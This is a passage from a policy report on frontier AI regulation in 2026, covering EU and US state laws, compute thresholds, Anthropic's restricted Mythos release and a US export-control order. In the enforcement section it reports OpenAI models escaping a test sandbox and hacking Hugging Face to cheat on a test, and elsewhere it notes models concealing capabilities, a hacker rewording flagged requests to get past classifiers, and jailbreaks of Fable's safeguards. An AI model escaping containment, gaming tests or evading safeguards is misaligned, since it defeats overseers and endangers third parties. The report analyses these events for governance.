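|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Above 10<sup>26</sup> | Above 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Company size | No test | Revenue above $500 million for most duties | Same as California |
| Incident reports | Without undue delay | Within 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Within 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
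| Evaluations | Required | Developer describes its own approach and results | Same as California |
| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Supervisor | European Commission's AI Office | Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General | Office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General |
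| Start | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The penalties differ greatly in size. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the European maximum would be $600 million. California's $1 million equals 26 minutes of that company's revenue, so the state relies more on the embarrassment of a public lawsuit than on the fine.

Only the European law lets the supervisor act against the model itself. The Commission can restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The California and New York laws give those states what Sastry and colleagues call visibility, but neither lets the state stop a training run or a release because it considers the model too dangerous. New York forbids a large developer to operate there without filing a disclosure statement, but the fine for not filing is $1,000 a day.

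### The first year of enforcement

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, including its flagship Sol, had broken out of a secure test environment. According to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, the models used an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. California's SB 53 did not cover the incident, and the law's author, Scott Wiener, called that a mistake, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

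The definitions in SB 53 explain the gap. Loss of control over a model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's use of deception against its developer to get around monitoring can be reportable without an injury, but only if the deception demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The RAISE Act has the same definitions, so its 72-hour deadline would probably not have applied either.

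Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August, and its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

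Compliance with the simpler duties was patchy. In August the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 published summaries of training data and estimated that another 20 were missing. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that an AI Office official had said in March that some smaller providers were forthcoming while larger ones hesitated to share information. No fine under the European or Californian rules for frontier models seems to have become public by early December 2026.

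### How many companies the laws cover

New York's office will have to publish a list of the large developers that file disclosure statements, but no official list exists yet, so outsiders have to estimate. Even SpaceXAI, which had the least compute of the five leading developers at the end of 2025, could perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in under five days at 40% of its chips' peak speed. All five therefore almost certainly meet the compute test in the state laws, and they also meet the revenue test. Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and the largest Chinese internet companies easily pass the revenue test and may have trained models large enough to meet the compute test. A reasonable guess is that California's heavier duties apply to between five and a dozen companies.

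The European threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP covers more developers. Epoch AI searched for models above it by starting with seven developers known to have enough hardware, then checking public leaderboards for others. Adding Anthropic, France's Mistral and several Chinese laboratories gives a total of perhaps ten to twenty-five.

Regulators can closely supervise so few companies. The European unit that evaluates frontier models has 36 staff, according to Stan. With twelve companies to watch, it could assign three people to each, enough to read every risk assessment and question the company about it. With a thousand companies, each employee would have to cover about 28. California can expect about 40 summaries of internal risk a year from ten companies, and a few specialists could study them properly.

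Large developers can also easily afford to fund their own oversight. New York will divide the cost of its office among them. If five developers shared a cost of $10 million a year, each would pay $2 million, and the office could employ about 40 people at $250,000 each. The same duties would be much harder to justify for a company with ten employees. It would have to write a framework, commission tests and keep someone available to report incidents, whether or not its models could do serious harm.

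If the thresholds stay where they are, the laws will cover many more models. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the European line within months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts a total of 103 to 306 by the end of 2028, or three to nine models for each of the 36 staff. An analysis described on JD Supra projects about 30 models above California's line by 2027 and more than 200 by the beginning of 2030. The number of companies will rise more slowly because one company can own many of these models.

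### How a model's size translates into FLOP

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before the run starts:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A model's parameters are its weights, and its *active* parameters are those it uses for a given piece of text, since many models use only a fraction at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per active parameter to make a prediction (one multiplication and one addition), and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

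A model with 100 billion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens therefore needs

6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> = 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, just above the European threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> and about an eighth of California's 10<sup>26</sup>. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of peak would finish in three and a half days. To reach California's threshold, the developer could increase both parameters and tokens by a factor of about 2.9, to 290 billion active parameters and 58 trillion tokens.

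The formula leaves out some of the computation used in training. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, requires the model to write many answers first, and this can take a lot of computation. California and New York count reinforcement learning towards their thresholds. Developers often keep both of the formula's inputs secret, so outsiders can rarely apply it precisely, but a cloud company can check the result against its rental records.

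### Whether compute still identifies the dangerous models

Two papers from 2024 set out the main positions. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler argued that compute was the best available first filter because it correlates with capability, developers can calculate it before training, and outsiders can verify it. They wanted compute to identify the models that deserve closer examination, and the results of that examination to determine what precautions a developer must take. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Sara Hooker, who then led research at the AI company Cohere, argued in effect that compute was a poor choice even for a first filter. She wrote that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast, so a fixed threshold would soon be wrong.

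Three developments have strengthened Hooker's case, and one is more efficient training. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continues, a capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today will take 10<sup>25</sup> in a little over two years. DeepSeek's V3 competed with leading American models on many benchmarks when it came out. Its main training run, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a third of the European threshold.

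Distillation widens the gap. Suppose a company trains a small model, with 30 billion active parameters, on 5 trillion tokens written by a stronger model. Training takes 9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. If the stronger model has 100 billion active parameters, writing the text takes another 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The total is less than a fifth of the European threshold, although the small model may have acquired much of the stronger one's ability. According to Mondaq, New York's original RAISE Act also covered models distilled from frontier models if the compute cost more than $5 million, but the amended law has no such test.

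Developers also get better results by letting a finished model reason for longer. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this weakens rules based on training compute. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP to produce a token, so 10 million tokens of reasoning about one problem take 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP. That is about a six-millionth of the model's training compute, and none of the three thresholds includes it. A user could therefore get more from a model on a single dangerous problem without changing the model's legal status.

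Heim and Koessler's position still has good support. Epoch AI finds that training compute is a useful proxy for capability because it tracks performance on benchmarks. The July hack also involved a flagship model from one of the largest developers, so SB 53's threshold covered the right company. The law missed the hack because it defines an incident narrowly. Most dangerous capabilities probably still appear first in large training runs. A compute threshold can therefore warn a government about a new capability, but after two or three years it will be little help in identifying who else has it. California's legislature recognised this in SB 53, finding that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

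### Other ways to choose whom to regulate

A government could instead let the threshold rise as models grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* also considers a threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Its median forecast is that 14 to 16 models a year would qualify through 2028, few enough for a small regulator to handle. But a model would escape the rules once others became much larger, even if it were still as dangerous. The European Commission can amend its threshold without a new law, and experts and national governments have urged it to do so. It had made no commitment when Bertuzzi reported in April.

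A threshold based on money has a similar effect. The original RAISE Act covered only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and at a compute cost above $100 million. At an illustrative $2 an hour for an H100, a run of that size costs about $140 million. If chips deliver twice as much computation per dollar every two years, the same run will cost $35 million four years later and fall outside the law.

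In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies instead of models, with a trigger such as $1 billion a year in spending on AI research and development. They reasoned that many risks come from how a company works, including how it secures its weights and uses models internally, rather than from any one model. California's revenue test partly follows this approach, but a laboratory with billions in investment and no revenue would avoid most of the duties. Any test of company size would also miss a small company that distils a dangerous model.

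A law could avoid that problem by measuring dangerous capabilities directly, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen. But nobody can test a model before it exists, so developers could not use the results to decide which precautions to take during training. Every developer would also have to run the tests to find out whether the law applied to it. The results can understate a model's capabilities if the testers are unskilled or the model conceals what it can do.

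These problems are smaller if the law uses compute to determine who must test their models and the test results to determine what happens next, as Heim and Koessler recommended. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions. It must consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can verify this. Both criteria favour keeping compute as the first test of whether the law applies.

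### Whether the regulated companies write the rules

Regulatory capture is a greater danger when a rule covers only a few companies, for a reason the economist Mancur Olson gave in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If a weaker rule saves an industry $50 million a year, each of five equal companies gains $10 million and has good reason to lobby for it, while each of 5,000 would gain only $10,000 and might not bother. AI developers also know far more about their own models than officials do, which adds to the danger.

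The history of the state laws gives some support to this worry. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. According to the law firm ZwillGen, it would have required annual outside audits, incident reports within 72 hours and the ability to shut a model down completely. SB 53 has none of these requirements. A California Legislature analysis shows that late amendments to SB 53 removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

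*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that other late changes narrowed the protection for whistleblowers. SB 53's new protections cover only employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer without that responsibility who discovered a danger would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. New York also reduced its penalties. The bill its legislature first passed had fines of $10 million to $30 million per violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law*.

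The companies also decide much of what compliance requires. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standards for the disclosures. Because a developer must follow the framework it writes, it has a reason to promise less. The legislature found that the major developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily.

The experts who advise on these laws come from a small group, and some of them move between government and industry. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53 from the Carnegie Endowment, lists where contributors went after finishing their work on it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had co-led the state report on which SB 53 draws, joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, an adviser on the guide, joined OpenAI, and Michael Chen joined the California office that receives the incident reports.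 A regulator whose staff may hope to work for one of five companies has a reason to stay on good terms with those companies. These moves don't show that anyone's advice was biased, and the state needs people who understand the technology.

Other evidence counts against regulatory capture. These state laws put most of the burden on incumbents and exempt newcomers from most duties until they have $500 million in revenue, whereas incumbents often use regulation to keep out newcomers, who find the paperwork harder to afford. The companies were also divided. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it, while industry groups lobbied against it. Anthropic already did most of what the law required, so its endorsement may show that the law requires little, but the law turned a voluntary promise into one that the Attorney General can enforce.

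There is also a respectable case for letting developers write their own frameworks. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues for starting with mandatory transparency because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, at a time when the federal government tests some models before release and Congress has proposals for a national law. On that view, weak early rules are acceptable if governments tighten them as they learn more.

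There are some signs of this. Illinois has passed a similar law, and New York restored the 72-hour deadline that California had dropped. In May 2026 Andrew Gounardes, the New York state senator who had introduced the RAISE amendments, proposed another bill that would require the new office to set minimum standards for developers' frameworks by July 2028. If it passes, the large developers will no longer decide for themselves how much they must promise in their frameworks, although they will have two years to lobby over the minimum.

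## Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can decide who uses the model without waiting for a law. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic held back from general release Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model with an unusual ability to find and exploit flaws in software. It gave about fifty organisations access so that they could repair important software before attackers had a comparable model.

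### Lending the tool and keeping the weights

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave this kind of arrangement its name. Shevlane notes that a model is both information and a tool. Anyone who has the weights can copy, alter and share them, but a developer can also let people use the model without giving them the weights. The developer then needs *use controls*, which govern who may use the model and for what, and *modification and reproduction controls*, which stop people from getting around the use controls by altering the model or building their own version.

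Publishing only part of a model is a poor substitute for restricting access to it. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT produced offensive text, so they released the model without the last piece of code it needed to write anything. The model was unusable as released, but anyone who found replacement code online could use it without restriction.

A provider of a hosted model has several tools:

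- **Choosing customers.** The provider can serve fifty organisations and refuse everyone else. If it sent the weights to the same fifty, any of them could pass on a copy.
- **Verifying identity.** Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), individual security researchers must show government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply a business registration number. A downloaded model can require a licence key, but this is less secure than a login to the developer's own servers.
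- **Filtering requests.** Separate AI systems, called classifiers, look for dangerous requests and block them or send them to a weaker model. Someone who has the weights can leave out the classifiers and retrain the model so that it no longer refuses.
- **Monitoring use.** Anthropic generally keeps customers' traffic with its strongest models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. A developer cannot see what people do with a downloaded copy.
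- **Closing accounts.** A provider can cut off a customer who breaks the rules, whereas someone with a downloaded copy can carry on.
- **Changing or withdrawing the model.** A provider can correct a weakness for every user at once, or retire the model. Old downloads keep working.

Shevlane describes ways to protect downloaded models, such as encrypting the weights so that they can't be used without a secret key, but he says it is hard to control software on other people's computers.

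Filtering and monitoring also fail on hosted models when the provider cannot tell what the user intends. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker who used two older hosted models, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. He told the models he was carrying out an authorised security test. In more than 1,000 sessions, Opus flagged nine violations of its usage policy and GPT-5.2 flagged one, and each time he reworded the request and got what he wanted. A professional tester might have typed the same words, so identity checks are particularly useful in security work, where whether a request is legitimate often depends on the customer's authority to test the system.

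### Who got the head start

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), states that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. The model also combined several flaws in the core of Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a computer.

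Anthropic shared the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. Its eleven outside launch partners were Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business; the hardware makers Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco; the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were to find and fix flaws in their own code and in open-source software, and share what they learned. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

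On 2 June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing, from over 15 countries and in sectors such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly received access too, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

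Even a short customer list can leak. An unauthorised group reportedly reached the restricted model within days of its launch, according to VKTR.

### From a closed list to tiers

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. When Fable's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Glasswing members could use Mythos 5, which lacks the cybersecurity filters. Three days after the release, a US government order took both models offline temporarily.

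The release shows how much discretion the company had. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it judged its own safeguards ready. Outside testers provided some evidence for this. Participants in a bug bounty spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that lets a user work as if the safeguards were absent. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test, and Anthropic alone decided the results were good enough.

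In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a programme with three tiers. *Defense Access* covers work such as analysing malware and is open to individuals. Anthropic aims to decide on these applications within two days. *Red Team Access* is for organisations that attack computer systems with the owner's permission, and allows up to 75 approved users. *Specialized Access* is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and allows up to 25. Anthropic reviews applications for this tier together with the US government.

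OpenAI opened its programme to more people sooner. In April it was expanding Trusted Access for Cyber to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. These users could apply for a version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer security requests. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a more restricted preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported that by August the company had divided its programme, now called Daybreak, into Blue and Red tiers.

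OpenAI first released its most capable security model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small number of approved customers in November because of fears that it could make cyberattacks much more powerful, according to Shao's *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026). Red-tier customers need a further approval to use it, according to *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026), from the software directory TrustList. Anthropic and OpenAI now have much the same system, in which the public gets a filtered model and customers who want fewer filters have to pass more checks.

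### How far ahead the model was

An attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on both skills. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit writing, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval, 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about two weeks after Glasswing began, was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

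Those central estimates put Anthropic's lead over its closest rival at about four months of progress, though the intervals overlap. Some early comparisons found almost no lead because they tested an older, weaker version of Mythos Preview, or used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers frontier models' abilities in this area to be on trend.

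Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at *finding* flaws. Twenty-one notable organisations published 262% more serious vulnerabilities in May than their 2025 baseline. In June, notable organisations published about 1,500, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos, according to Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026). But spending on finding flaws also rose sharply, and older models might have found many of the same ones with the same budget. The security start-up AISLE said that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

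Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had already used other AI scanners. Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better, which saves the people who check its reports a lot of time.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

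The best public record of what happened next covers only open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals on a dashboard, and the security mailing list Openwall (2026) has some of the May figures.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects concerned | 281 | 680 |
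| Fixed | 97 | 629 |

By November maintainers had fixed 12% of the flaws reported to them, up from 6% in May. Over those 164 days they received about 21 new reports and released about three fixes a day. At that rate of fixes, clearing the remaining 4,458 reports would take almost four years, although many will turn out to need no fix.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower figure of 217 fixes. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) attributes the difference to VulnCheck counting only entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every fix that Anthropic knows a maintainer has released. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain its sharp tone. On either count, maintainers had fixed only a small share.

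Anthropic finds possible flaws faster than people can check them. In October its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that the company had found over 29,000 possible flaws but manually reviewed only about 6,000. The new service lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves, which shifts work to people who are often unpaid. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, analysed 34 of 45 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones. Anthropic's outside reviewers had confirmed a far higher share, 94.2% of the findings they checked, but they had seen only 6,376 of the 37,966, and curl is an unusually hard test.

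Companies with paid security staff did much better. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Glasswing's partners together found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. The public ledger omits their fixes to their own software, so the total number of repairs is unknown and probably much higher than 629.

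According to the same update, business customers had used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to fix over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They could change their own code without waiting for a volunteer. This suggests that, for many organisations, having staff to make repairs mattered more than access to the restricted model.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities it could attribute to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But the number would also be low if the head start had worked, because its purpose was to get flaws fixed before attackers used them.

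Defenders seem to have used the head start unevenly. Large software companies fixed many flaws before comparable models were widely available, but most of the reported open-source flaws were still unfixed seven months later. By then OpenAI had released several generations of security models and, Uren argues, free models had become useful for much ordinary hacking. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months of June. In August it added $35 million in credits to help open-source developers make repairs, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). This help might have achieved more if it had come before developers received so many reports.

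### Objections to a private gatekeeper

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos Preview. A security company with access could improve its products while a competitor waited, and Anthropic, an unelected company, was deciding which hospitals or banks to protect first.

One reply is that outsiders benefit too. A hospital that runs Windows gets Microsoft's repairs without using Mythos, though those repairs don't cover software that only the hospital uses. Shevlane also denies that publishing a model would share the developer's power, because publication lets everyone use the model as they like but gives them no say in how anyone else uses it. He suggests sharing that power by having governments or independent bodies set the rules for access. In April Anthropic wrote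 that an independent body might eventually be the best place for this kind of work. By October the company had involved the US government in the top tier, which adds a check on Anthropic but could leave security testers at an electricity company abroad dependent on the US government's goodwill.

Outsiders also had trouble checking whether the model was as dangerous as Anthropic claimed, because publishing details of unfixed flaws would help attackers. Anthropic partly addresses this by immediately publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a description of each flaw, and releasing the description later. Anyone can then recalculate the hash to confirm that Anthropic had the same description when it published the hash. A match doesn't show that the flaw is real or serious, so tests by bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute matter more.

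In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin gave a 50% chance that they had been. He argued that the right response depends on what the model can do, not how far ahead of others it is. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, thought the restriction sounded necessary (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026).

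Restriction can also be good for business. Built In's *The Conversation About Claude Mythos Misses a Bigger Risk* reports that some people saw the limited release as posturing before Anthropic's expected share offering. Calling a model too dangerous to sell advertises its ability, and some of Fable's limits protect Anthropic from competitors. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable gives worse answers to questions about building cutting-edge AI. But Anthropic gave up two months of general sales of its best model, and the evidence on exploit writing does not depend on Anthropic's motives. The company's commercial interest is a good reason to have someone outside the company review which requests it blocks.

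### Copying a hosted model through its answers

Distillation can spread a hosted model's abilities even if nobody steals the weights. A competitor that trains its own model on the hosted model's answers usually gets an imperfect copy, but it avoids much of the work of discovering how to produce good answers. The copy may also lack the original's safeguards.

Shevlane recommended limiting how many requests each user can make, but someone trying to copy a model can get round this by opening many accounts. At Fable 5's launch price of $50 per million tokens of output, a billion tokens of answers on one subject would cost $50,000. Spread over 1,000 accounts, that is $50 each, similar to what ordinary customers spend. The provider then has to look for patterns across accounts, such as similar questions or shared payment details.

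Anthropic says it has detected large-scale attempts to distil Claude to train competing models in authoritarian countries. When Fable's classifiers flag possible distillation, Opus 4.8 answers instead, so the copier trains on a weaker model's answers. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web. Distillation is also a common and often legitimate way to make a small model from a large one, so a provider has to judge who is doing it and why.

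A closed customer list like Glasswing's makes copying the model harder, because a distiller has few accounts to hide among. A general release weakens that protection, because the provider has to find the copiers among millions of users. Closing their accounts does not recover the answers they have already collected.

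## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 after deciding on its own that the model was safe enough. Three days later, the US Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or to Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it turned both models off for everyone. The department imposed the requirement in a single letter to Anthropic, without a new law, a published rule or a court hearing. *License to model* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, identifies the order as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models.

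### An order that made review voluntary

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that let developers choose whether to show the government their models before release. He had called off the signing of an earlier draft on 21 May, about three hours before the ceremony. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) says that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had phoned him that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on a worry in the industry that voluntary review could turn into a licensing system.

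Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. Most of it concerns defences against cyberattack. Section 3 deals with frontier models, and the official text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a process with three steps:

1. The government measures a model's hacking ability against a classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence agency, decides whether it is a "covered frontier model".
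2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get early access.

Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to work out the details. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary process would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part. It also warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about models could attract attackers.

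### From the letter to the restoration

Anthropic gave the government a preview of its new model and released it on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way past Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The letter threatened criminal penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. The order took effect immediately, and a customer's address or bank card does not show their nationality. Anthropic disabled both models within hours.

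On 26 June, Lutnick let an approved list of organisations use Mythos 5 again. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees could use it too. The list had over 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and Fable 5 stayed offline.

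He dropped the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced at the same time that the company would give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report significant jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for government testing. Some of these commitments extended existing work, but Anthropic was now promising most of what the executive order had left optional for developers. It was still working with the government on when other members of Project Glasswing could regain access to Mythos 5.

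### What the two sides said about the danger

The government never published its evidence, so its case comes mostly from officials and former officials. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". In a post quoted in *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (Tsai, 2026), Sacks reasoned that Fable is Mythos with guardrails, so anyone who gets past the guardrails has Mythos. Anthropic could not easily dismiss this argument, because it had spent two months explaining why Mythos was too dangerous for general release.

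Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the letter before a House committee in July. He would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, but said the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). When asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department.

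Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gave a very different account, saying that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company argued that if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no frontier developer could release a new model. Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report, and its own older Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found them. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code exploiting one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

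If those tests are right, an attacker who lost access to Fable could have got the same help from a competitor's model. But the tests cover only the technique that Amazon reported, and someone who has found one way past a safeguard may find a more useful one. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. That is awkward for the government, because Kessler had named CAISI as the source of such assessments.

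Some observers suspected revenge, because the Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over how the military could use its models. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration, said he could not tell whether the order was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. The government's treatment of OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence against the revenge theory, though the government used a gentler method in that case.

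### A licence requirement for one company

Lutnick used an *is-informed letter*, a notice to a single company that BIS had often used to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without public comment, and the government does not publish it. Lutnick's letter covered every foreign national in the world. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, these letters usually concern specific buyers who might be helping to develop weapons, and a public rule often follows.

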